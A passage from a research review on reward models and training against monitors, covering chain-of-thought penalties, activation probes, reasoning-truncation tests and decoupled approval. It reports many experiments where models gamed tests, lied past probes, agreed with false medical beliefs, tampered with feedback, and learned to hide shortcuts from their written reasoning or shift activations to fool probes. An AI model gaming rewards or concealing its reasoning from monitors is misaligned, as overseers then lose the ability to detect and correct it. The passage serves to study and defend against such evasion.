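| Llama PRM, 8 solutions | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama ORM, 8 solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

When the question was removed from their input, the reward models kept roughly 70 to 80% of the improvement from selection. When the question was replaced with a wrong one, selection with the Llama reward models gave worse results than no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models favor solutions that are coherent and consistent with whatever question is in the input, whether or not the reasoning follows from that question. The outcome reward model (ORM) behaved the same way, so the weakness isn't specific to scoring steps.

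The results show that most of the reward models' usefulness in these tests requires no understanding of the problem, but they don't prove that the models can't follow reasoning. Good results without the question are not in themselves a fault, because a solution usually restates the numbers it works with, and even a person could check much of it without seeing the question. A good scorer should also notice when the question doesn't match the solution.

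Checking for coherence is enough when the solutions come from a model that is trying to solve the problem, because coherent solutions then tend to be right. Training against the scorer weakens this connection because it reinforces coherence whether or not the answer is right. In the programming task, a model could copy the program and then write a coherent derivation, which could still score highly.

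### Making a step scorer fit for training

Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a PRM by training a model against it before relying on the PRM. In their study, the PRMs passed the editing tests for style but then rewarded style during training. The training test also has to run long enough. In *Stop Summation*, the minimum rule looked safe for more than 200 updates, so a trial of 100 would have missed the collapse.

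Developers can also keep retraining the scorer on the model's latest work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the researchers trained a second model to predict the process score where no human criticisms were available. A frozen version became steadily less accurate as the judge's writing changed, while a version updated throughout training stayed accurate. Retraining requires a continuing supply of reliable labels, and the researchers had human criticisms for about 36,000 of their 164,000 examples. Compared with using an outcome reward, each update took 26% longer for the smaller judge and 17% longer for the larger one. Retraining also can't correct mistakes in the labels. If GPT-5-mini counts repeated criticisms as new ones, the second model learns to do so too.

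*Stop Summation* suggests using process reward models (PRMs) that write out an assessment, since these might detect an empty answer or endless repetition. But GPT-5-mini writes out its assessments and still rewarded repeated criticisms until the researchers told it what to look for. A more direct fix for empty answers is to give the scorer the whole solution before it scores any step.

Different training data could reduce the scorer's preference for coherence. Xu and colleagues propose examples that teach the scorer how a solution should change when the question changes, and Tiwari and colleagues propose training on fluent solutions that contain errors. They also suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses. Such a combination might have prevented the one-sentence answers, because a PRM that estimates the chance of success should give a low score to a weak model that has only said it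 will start. Fluent but flawed reasoning could still score well with both PRMs if neither detects the flaw.

Until someone tests these proposals in long training runs, the best-supported safeguard is to base part of the reward on known correct answers and limit the weight of the step scores. Developers also need a set of problems with known answers that they never use for training. If the PRM's score keeps rising while accuracy on those problems falls, they can stop the run and go back to an earlier version of the model.

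## Experiments that penalise written reasoning

A process reward model scores whether a model's steps are correct, while a monitor checks whether they reveal misconduct. Developers can add a monitor penalty, which deducts reward whenever the monitor flags a rollout. Experiments can show whether the model then stops misbehaving or only stops writing about it.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of this at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model similar to o3-mini to write code and scored it with automated tests. The model found two general ways to pass the tests without solving the task, and it often wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was using them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack"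 as an example of what models write in such cases.

The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. It caught 60% of these shortcuts when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. After a little training, the agent became more capable and more honest. After more training, it still took shortcuts at a significant rate but no longer revealed them in its reasoning, and the monitor missed almost all of them.

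The way advantages are calculated may explain why the same penalty could help at first and then fail. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. Each pass earns 1, and the monitor deducts 1 from any attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Rollouts | Number | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 6 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
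| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Honest pass | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Honest failure | 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut less likely, but the unspoken shortcut still gets the same advantage as an honest pass. If honest passes are more common than unspoken shortcuts, training mostly reinforces honest work. If the task is so hard that honest work almost never passes, the unspoken shortcut may be the only behaviour left to reinforce. This can happen without the model planning it, although the deterrence model described earlier gives a similar result for an agent that does plan.

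### A small training run at Google

More recently, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed an existing small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results, which count different things.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
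|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with gaming | Rose by 26%, relative to the start |
| Hacking-related wording | Fell by 61%, relative to the start |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first measure is based on the model's solutions and comes closest to counting how much gaming took place. The second is based on the model's vocabulary. Judged by vocabulary alone, gaming would appear to have fallen by more than half. The third compares the two kinds of evidence to measure how often the model took a shortcut without mentioning it.

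As a rough calculation, suppose the solution features track shortcuts exactly, and the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some number of attempts at the start, mentioning 888 and leaving 112 unmentioned. By the end, it would take 1,260 in the same number of attempts, mentioning about 801 and leaving 459 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, but mentioned ones would have fallen by only 10%, much less than the 61% fall in telltale wording. The model may have used fewer telltale words each time it mentioned a shortcut, or dropped them from reasoning that led to no shortcut. The solution features may also count shortcuts poorly. At the end of this run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

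Google also did a comparable run in which the scorer could not see the reasoning, and the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about hacking, rather than the model simply becoming terser as it trained. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in gaming, since models often learn to game a reward without any penalty on their reasoning.

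The size of the effect may differ between developers' models. Cheng points out that Gemini models, including the weaker ones, score higher than OpenAI's on a benchmark of how well a model controls what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more control could presumably learn faster to leave things out of its reasoning.

General scores for how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor might not reveal such a change. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a model that learns only to stop mentioning its misaligned goals. If the rest of its reasoning is unaffected, its monitorability score stays the same.

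### When a reward on reasoning is harmless

Mistral's bonus for reasoning in the user's language also rewards written reasoning, but it gives the model no reason to hide anything. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026) proposes a way to tell before training whether a reward gives the model such a reason. It divides the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict if the output reward favours a way of working that the reasoning reward discourages the model from writing down. They are aligned if the reasoning reward encourages the model to write down work that improves the output, and orthogonal if neither is the case.

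Mistral's bonus looks orthogonal, since a model can describe the same steps in French or English. A reward for writing out the intermediate results of a long multiplication would be aligned, because those results help the model get the right answer. A penalty for mentioning the leaked file conflicts with a reward for passing tests if copying from the file is an easy way to pass.

The framework predicts that conflicting rewards will make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, and training runs in several environments confirmed this. The runs also showed that conflicting rewards are difficult to optimise. A penalty on reasoning doesn't instantly produce a model that hides everything, which fits the gradual change in Google's run.

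A penalty can change category even if its wording stays the same. If designers remove the leaked file, the model has nothing to copy, so the penalty for mentioning it no longer conflicts with the tests. But if there is a second leak they don't know about, a general penalty for talk of copying still conflicts with the tests. Designers usually add a monitor penalty because they suspect that the output reward reinforces misconduct they can't detect in the output, and the two rewards conflict when that suspicion is correct.

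*Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025) tested how several common forms of training pressure affect monitorability, which it measured by how well a monitor could predict an important hidden fact from the model's reasoning. After allowing for differences in accuracy, it found no consistent effect from length penalties or from KL penalties, which discourage a model from drifting away from its starting version. Penalising the model whenever the monitor predicted correctly made the monitor's predictions worse, but rewarding the model for helping the monitor didn't reliably improve them.

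Those results are reassuring about ordinary length and KL penalties, but they don't cover every task. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could lead a model to skip important steps. Golechha and colleagues found that, under a KL penalty, models trained on a task that could be gamed learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly.

Even without a monitor, the KL penalty can favour honest-sounding reasoning. If the trained model now writes a passage almost every time, the penalty for that passage is roughly proportional to ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting model would have written it. Suppose the starting model would open with an ordinary solution plan one time in ten and with a plan to cheat one time in a million. The penalty is then 2.3 units for the ordinary plan and 13.8 for the plan to cheat. The starting model is more likely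 to write a cheating program after a plan to cheat than after an ordinary plan, so suppose the program adds 0.7 units in the first case and 6.9 in the second. The total penalty is 14.5 for cheating openly and 9.2 for cheating after honest-sounding reasoning. Both rollouts get the same reward from the tests, so training favours the misleading one.

With other probabilities, the open cheat would incur a smaller KL penalty. This and the difference in tasks may partly explain why the two studies disagree. In the framework's terms, a KL penalty is harmless when the starting model would have written the useful reasoning anyway, and in conflict when success depends on text it would almost never have written.

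### Reasoning that nobody scored

After their 2025 experiments, OpenAI's researchers proposed scoring only the model's outputs and hiding its reasoning from the scorer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether this protects the reasoning. It found two ways that a penalty on the output can still change the reasoning.

The first is that the same network generates both the reasoning and the outputs, so an update that makes the outputs look safer may make all its text look safer, including the reasoning.

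The second occurs because a model writes its output after its reasoning, so the reasoning affects the output. Suppose the model copies the program from the leaked file and gets a reward of 1, less 0.5 if its final message mentions the file. If its reasoning mentions the file, the final message also does so 80% of the time, and the average reward is 0.6. If its reasoning doesn't mention the file, the final message does so only 10% of the time, and the average reward is 0.95. Training therefore favours reasoning that leaves the file out, even though no scorer reads the reasoning.

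In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer by running a script. The researchers randomised the answers, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the right answer from the script. They penalised outputs that mentioned the script and never scored the reasoning. After training, the model submitted the right answer almost every time, but its reasoning was less likely to mention reading the script than when it was trained without the penalty.

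A fall in flagged rollouts is usually ambiguous. In this experiment, however, a model that answers correctly has almost certainly read the script, so leaving the script out of its reasoning can't be a sign of honesty.

A second experiment gave a smaller Qwen model questions with a hint that contained the answer. The correct answers were again random. With a penalty on outputs that mentioned the hint, the model also mentioned it much less in its reasoning, but still used the hint.

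The third experiment needs a different interpretation, because it shows that an output penalty can change how a model works, which is a separate concern from whether the model hides its work. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the researchers penalised outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded form then disappeared from the reasoning as well. But the behaviour in question was writing out the expansion, so leaving it out meant the behaviour didn't occur. In reply to a reader, the researchers agreed that this was not an example of obfuscation.

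To block both routes, the researchers had separate models write the reasoning and the output, and they removed the credit that reasoning earned for leading to a safe-looking output. With the script, the two changes together prevented the spread completely and kept the reward high. With the hints, they preserved the mentions in the reasoning, but the model earned almost no reward. The results support the proposed explanation.

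The length of training may matter too. In an earlier version of the script experiment, the researchers usually stopped after 10,000 attempts, when the model passed 82.6% of the time on average. In one run that they continued to 40,000 attempts, the model passed 87% of the time, and a judge's average score for how often its reasoning mentioned reading the script fell to 0.05, where 1 means always. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that short experiments may underestimate the effect.

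### Silence on new tasks

If a model learned only not to mention one script, developers could still monitor it on other tasks. Another group of researchers tested whether the habit carries over to other tasks. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice tasks that included leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. They instructed the models to ignore this information but gave higher rewards to answers that used it. In some runs, a second model penalised any mention of the leaked information in the reasoning. In others, it penalised mentions only in the summary that followed.

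There were four such tasks. The researchers trained on three at a time and tested on the fourth, and also on questions in which a user held a dangerous medical belief. They repeated each run four times with different random seeds.

When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models gamed the training tasks almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of it. On the new tasks, they also gamed the reward without mentioning it. The same thing happened even when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical case, a model trained this way agreed with a user's mistaken belief about first aid for burns.

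The published graphs of these effects show the clearest of the four runs, so they don't indicate how often the habit spreads this strongly. The habit was also weaker when the researchers placed the leaked information in ordinary sentences instead of between special markers. With ordinary sentences, the larger model still showed the habit on two of the four tasks, but not clearly on the other two. All these models could use a leak without writing anything about it. The results are good evidence that silence can spread to new tasks, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in a large commercial model.

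Habits unrelated to concealment can also spread to reasoning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. A reward model fitted to people's preferences scored the stories but not the reasoning. After 200 training steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

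The prompts came from an online forum, r/WritingPrompts. The model named this forum in 1% of its reasoning at the start of training and in 59% at the end. Meanwhile, the stories became worse. Scores on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Naming the forum hid nothing, and may even have helped readers understand how the model interpreted its task. It could have become common because it led to stories that the reward model scored highly, or because it happened to accompany them. Either way, the reward model's scoring had shaped text that it was never given. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model with their own method, Dynalize, in which a second model looks for patterns that the reward model seems to score highly and penalises them in the responses. This also limited the repeated patterns in the reasoning.

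In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined training with checkable answers across several families of models. They found that reasoning can become easier to monitor early in training, but that this depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. Leaving the reasoning unscored is therefore only one of the conditions that affect how easy it is to monitor.

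### The case for leaving reasoning unscored

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, explain why unscored reasoning is valuable. Developers reward a model's outputs for looking helpful and harmless, so an output is poor evidence of what the model would do if it didn't have to look that way. Under an outcome reward, the reasoning only has to help produce a good answer, so it may contain things the model would lose reward for putting in its output, such as an intention to cheat.

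Penalising the reasoning makes that evidence less useful. Suppose a model copies from the leaked file in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, and a monitor catches 95 of these and never flags honest work. Of the 905 rollouts it passes, 5 are copies, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that after training against the monitor, the model copies just as often but the monitor catches only 5 copies. Of the 995 rollouts it passes, 95 are copies, or 9.5%. Developers would then learn almost nothing from a clean verdict, since 10% of all rollouts are copies. Flagged rollouts would also fall from 95 to 5, so the training would appear to have reduced copying.

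The damage should be smaller where a model needs its written reasoning to do the task. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers as the model produces each token. To do further computation on the result of a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning must contain information that the model is using. They distinguish this need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so.

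Copying a program takes little thought, so a model doesn't need to mention the leaked file in its reasoning, and a penalty can easily remove the mention. A long attack on a computer network would probably require written planning. Most of the experiments above used shortcuts that need little reasoning, so they may exaggerate how much penalties would weaken monitoring for the most complicated misconduct. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that needs to write out its reasoning might write down only the harmless-looking part, or use words in ways that people can't interpret. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning.

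*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, follows this argument with qualifications. It recommends that, "all else equal", developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It declines to recommend that they publish their models' reasoning, because public attention could push developers to tidy it up. Korbak and colleagues share this worry but take no position on publication.

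Keeping reasoning hidden from the reward function also takes care. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to it during training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

### Objections

Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision could make models much safer by changing how they reason. They accept that developers might reasonably choose to score reasoning in this way if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made its reasoning only slightly harder to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar exception.

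Another objection is that all training against misconduct relies on imperfect signals. Models can fool a judge that reads outputs just as they can fool one that reads reasoning, yet few people conclude that developers should stop judging outputs. Some researchers therefore think developers should ask which signals to train on and which to keep for testing. Developers could train against several different monitors and hold back others to test the trained model.

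Some opponents of scoring written reasoning accept that there is nothing uniquely wrong with it in principle. They argue that developers need at least one good test that training has not affected, and that written reasoning is the best candidate. The spillover results complicate this argument, because training affected the reasoning even when only the outputs were scored. The same results also weaken the plan to train on some monitors and hold back others. A held-back monitor is useful only if it relies on evidence that training didn't change, but a penalty on the summary also made the monitor of the reasoning less effective.

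A more speculative argument for scoring reasoning is that requiring good conduct in both the reasoning and the output might produce a model with a more consistent character. If a model reasons one way and presents itself in another, training may be teaching it to play two roles. Scoring both could work if the penalty is applied before the model has learned to misbehave, and so has little to hide. Once an output reward reinforces cheating, however, the rollout that looks most consistent may be one in which the model cheats and mentions it in neither the reasoning nor the output.

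The purpose of the penalty also matters. Developers might penalise rude language or confusing formatting in reasoning that users can see, which need not conflict with the task. One researcher worries that many small product decisions like these could gradually leave developers without readable evidence when they need it for something serious.

To apply Korbak and colleagues' exception, developers would need to know how much a model's behaviour had improved and how much harder it had become to monitor. They can't learn either from the monitor they trained against. Tasks like the one with the script offer a way to measure both, because the model's success shows what it did whether or not it wrote about it. If successes become rarer along with mentions of the cheating, the penalty has reduced the cheating, but if only the mentions become rarer, the model has learned to cheat without mentioning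 it.

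## Experiments with signals the model does not write

A model can change its written reasoning just by writing something else. Reward might be safer if it were based on evidence the model doesn't write, such as the activity inside its network or its behaviour when a program interrupts it. But training also changes the network that produces this evidence.

### How a probe's verdict enters the reward

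A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using the model's activations on labelled examples, such as truthful and deceptive answers. They choose a threshold above which the probe flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

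Developers can use the verdict before training to label which of two answers is better. During reinforcement learning, they can deduct reward from flagged rollouts or drop those rollouts from the update (screening). They can also add the probe's score to the training objective and calculate directly which parameter changes would lower it. This gives the optimiser much more information about how to lower the score than one number per rollout does.

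Developers must also decide whether the probe reads the activations of the model in training or those of a frozen copy that processes the same text. The model can lower the probe's score in either case by writing different text, but it can lower the score by representing the same text differently only if the probe reads its own activations.

A network with fixed parameters computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text. If a frozen copy of the model reads only the task and the final program, the probe therefore gives the honest program and the identical copied one the same score. That score is an outcome reward, even though it is computed from activations. To tell the two rollouts apart, the probe needs activations from the whole rollout, including the moment when the model reads the leaked file.

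### When a lie detector produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples in which an assistant knows certain facts and a user asks about one of them. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The example pairs a response that admits the incident with one that denies it.

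The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated labellers valued a truthful response at 1, a lie that the probe caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2, so the best strategy is to lie without being caught. These values represent people who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels in two ways. With GRPO, the model wrote its own responses, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the model learned from the fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses without writing any of its own. They used the probe only during labelling, and always on the original model's activations.

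| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose above 85% once the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as detection got worse.

The labellers' values help to explain the GRPO result. If the probe catches a share q of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q on average. This is more than the 1 it would earn by telling the truth only when q is below one-third. The GRPO models lied even when the probe's detection rate was much higher than that, because they had learned to write the kinds of lie that it missed. GRPO lets a model find such lies by scoring several of its attempts at each question. DPO gives it much less opportunity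 to do this.

The results also depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty left about 90% of responses deceptive and undetected, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. The penalty's strength made much less difference with a probe that caught about 91% of lies.

These thresholds may not hold in other settings. The experiment used one dataset and a starting model that Meta had already trained to be honest. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave also warn that developers of reasoning models now use ever weaker drift penalties, which removes one of the conditions that favoured honesty.

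A smaller experiment also favours DPO. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to choose between responses from a 1-billion-parameter model. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14% with the probe, and to 11% with a text classifier instead. Probes kept out of training still detected toxicity well afterwards, scoring 0.94 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.87 after training with the text classifier. The researchers ran each version only once.

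*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, 2026) maps the outcomes of training with deception probes on coding tasks that a model could game. Zhou and Tao, who adapted its code, report in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) that training produced honest models when the probe penalty and the penalty for drifting from the starting model were both high enough. When the drift penalty was low, gaming and evasion of the probe were common. A strong probe penalty may therefore not be enough if the model can move far from where it started.

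### Probes on a changing network

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probes that read the activations of the model being trained. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, without written reasoning, on programming problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times.

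Researchers deducted reward for outputs that a probe had flagged, but the model still learned to game the tests in most runs. To find out how, they used the probe to score the same outputs twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. Early in training, the model wrote cheating programs that the probe missed even with the original activations. After gaming had become dominant, the model's activations also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it had with the original activations. An ordinary deduction was enough to produce this change, which earlier work had found when the probe was the main part of the reward or when training optimised directly against it.

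The probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. The simulated monitors did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real probe's mistakes because the probe repeats them, but it can't learn to exploit random errors. This fits Arbital's condition that the agent should be unable to predict the overseer's errors.

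Training the probe on the relevant kind of cheating helped. The researchers built one from the outputs of three earlier runs and repeated those runs with a penalty. The model didn't start gaming the reward in any of the repeats, and its activations didn't drift. In runs with new random seeds, the penalty still suppressed gaming, but the activations drifted, which lowered the probe's score by 0.32 on average. The probe could therefore become less reliable even when the model behaved well during training.

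Stronger penalties reduced gaming but increased drift. In the strongest version, which doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model producing only wrong answers. Screening prevented drift completely, but models could still learn from the cheating outputs that the probe missed.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a medical task that rewarded agreement with patients' mistaken beliefs, screening with a more sensitive probe and easier questions reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without that reward flaw. In a task about writing biographies, similar changes reduced fabrication only slightly. The biography probe had detected 68% of fabrications in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

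In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had more success with a frozen copy. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to retract or correct its own doubtful claims, and probes scored its attempts. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, but it still used probes after training to find doubtful claims and choose among corrections. Without the probes, the trained model produced 10% fewer false claims while making about as many checkable claims per response as before (63.4, compared with 63.6).

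The probes also ranked corrections about equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's, so there was no sign of the drift that Wong and colleagues found. The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave also read activations from the original model and still got evasion. It may matter more that Cundy and Gleave's labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth, while nothing in Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured a false claim.

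In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) report reducing gaming on a task similar to Wong and colleagues' programming task. They compared a model's activations on sentences about taking shortcuts with those on matched sentences about doing the work properly. They used the difference to score rollouts and reduced the reward of those with unusually high scores. Gaming fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for one small model and from 78.9% to 15.1% for another. A penalty from a language model that read the outputs reduced gaming nearly as much, to 31.6% and 23.6%.

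According to the paper, however, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. Every rollout on the same task has the same prompt, so all of them would get the same score, and it couldn't identify the ones that cheated. The results are hard to interpret until the researchers clarify where they read the activations.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

A program can also test how a model behaves when its reasoning is cut short. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task itself. A model that has used a shortcut should therefore be able to give a rewarded answer early in its reasoning, however long it goes on writing.

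Their test, called TRACE, cuts the written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. On mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each cut and calculates their average reward. The final score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. For example:

| Reasoning kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
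| Shortcut | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Honest solution | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

The averages approximate the area. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the starting model's average, on the assumption that the starting model didn't cheat.

Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with deliberate flaws. In some mathematics problems, the right answer appeared as the problem's ID number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number. The trained models often wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the flaw. To identify when a model had used a flaw, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or scored the response with a corrected checker.

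The experiments compared TRACE with language-model monitors that read the complete reasoning. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that were right. For a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, TRACE scored close to the maximum of 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only some of the mathematics problems had a flaw, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once the model had started to exploit it.

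This is strong evidence that TRACE can detect shortcuts that written reasoning conceals, at least when the shortcut is simple. TRACE can't assess a model that writes no reasoning, as with one small model in the programming tests. It is also unsuitable for questions that a model can answer by guessing or in a single step, because an honest model would succeed early too. If the starting model already cheats, the threshold is too high.

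### Using reasoning effort as a penalty

Wang and colleagues did not use TRACE as a penalty because they expected a penalty to teach models to cheat in ways that appear only when the reasoning is complete. It could also discourage efficient work, since a model that quickly finds an honest solution gets a high TRACE score.

Zhou and Tao tested a similar signal, a score that measures how early a model settles on the program it eventually submits, whether or not that program earns any reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming tasks with one visible test and additional hidden ones. The reward depended on the visible test, so the model could earn it by writing the expected result into its program. They counted an attempt as gaming if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

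The experiment compared three penalties, based on a probe, the commitment score at five cut points, and the commitment score at a single cut a quarter of the way through the reasoning. Before training, all three signals distinguished gaming from honest work moderately well, scoring between 0.73 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the share of attempts that gamed the test after 120 training steps.

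| Penalty | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Commitment, five cuts | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| Commitment, one cut | 93% | 13% | 9% |

A run without any penalty reached 98%. The researchers discarded and repeated one single-cut run in which the model had stopped passing even the visible test.

The probe's results do not show whether a working probe would help. The researchers had validated the probe at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an added exchange in which the model affirmed that it had been truthful. Its score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so it gave the model no usable signal.

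The commitment penalties worked as designed, and the median score was zero at the end of all six runs. Three of those runs still mostly gamed the test, because the model delayed settling on its answer until after the cuts. Among the runs with a single cut, the one that gamed most had the lowest average score. A developer who saw only these scores could not have told the runs apart, but the hidden tests separated them clearly. In the three runs that mostly gamed the test, at most 3% of attempts passed every test, compared with 30% to 42% in the other three.

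The penalty may have helped in those three runs, since all four runs without a usable signal ended in gaming. But even if it had no effect, the three better runs out of ten would all fall in the commitment group by chance one time in six. All the runs used the low drift penalty under which *The Obfuscation Atlas* found evasion common, so a stronger drift penalty might have changed the outcome.

Developers can also use a measure of reasoning effort without adding it to the reward. Wang and colleagues sorted a model's responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the underlying problems differed. The language model identified the ID numbers that gave away the answers, but it didn't find them when the researchers sorted the responses by the verdicts of a model that had read the reasoning. A developer who finds a leak this way can remove it from the training data.

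## Tests of training designs meant to prevent gaming

A model trained against a monitor or a probe can raise its reward by behaving better or by just looking better, and in many of the experiments above it learned to look better. Some researchers have therefore changed how feedback reaches the model instead of changing the detector. They have asked for feedback on actions the model didn't take, rewarded each step without counting its later results, rewarded admissions of cheating, or confined what a model learns from cheating to parameters that they later delete.

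### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval deals with actions that corrupt the feedback on those same actions. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with a supervisor who scores individual actions and takes their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise approval of its current action, not a sum of future rewards. But the score arrives after the action, so if the action altered the channel that carries the score, the agent gets a false score and training reinforces the tampering.

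In one design meant to prevent gaming, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. The training update uses only that score.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers the other half. The supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score.

| Feedback concerns | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
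|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With separate draws, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds 5 to both averages. Working still scores 1 higher, which is the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that whenever tampering shifts every score by the same amount, the measured difference equals the true difference on average.

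The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

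| Feedback during training | Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | Q-learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | Q-learning | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action | Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken | Policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
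| Approval of a separate action | Policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | Q-learning | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradients, which are also used to train language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. With Q-learning, most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with both methods. About 6% of episodes probably involve accidental contact with the blocks, since the agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving them.

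The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

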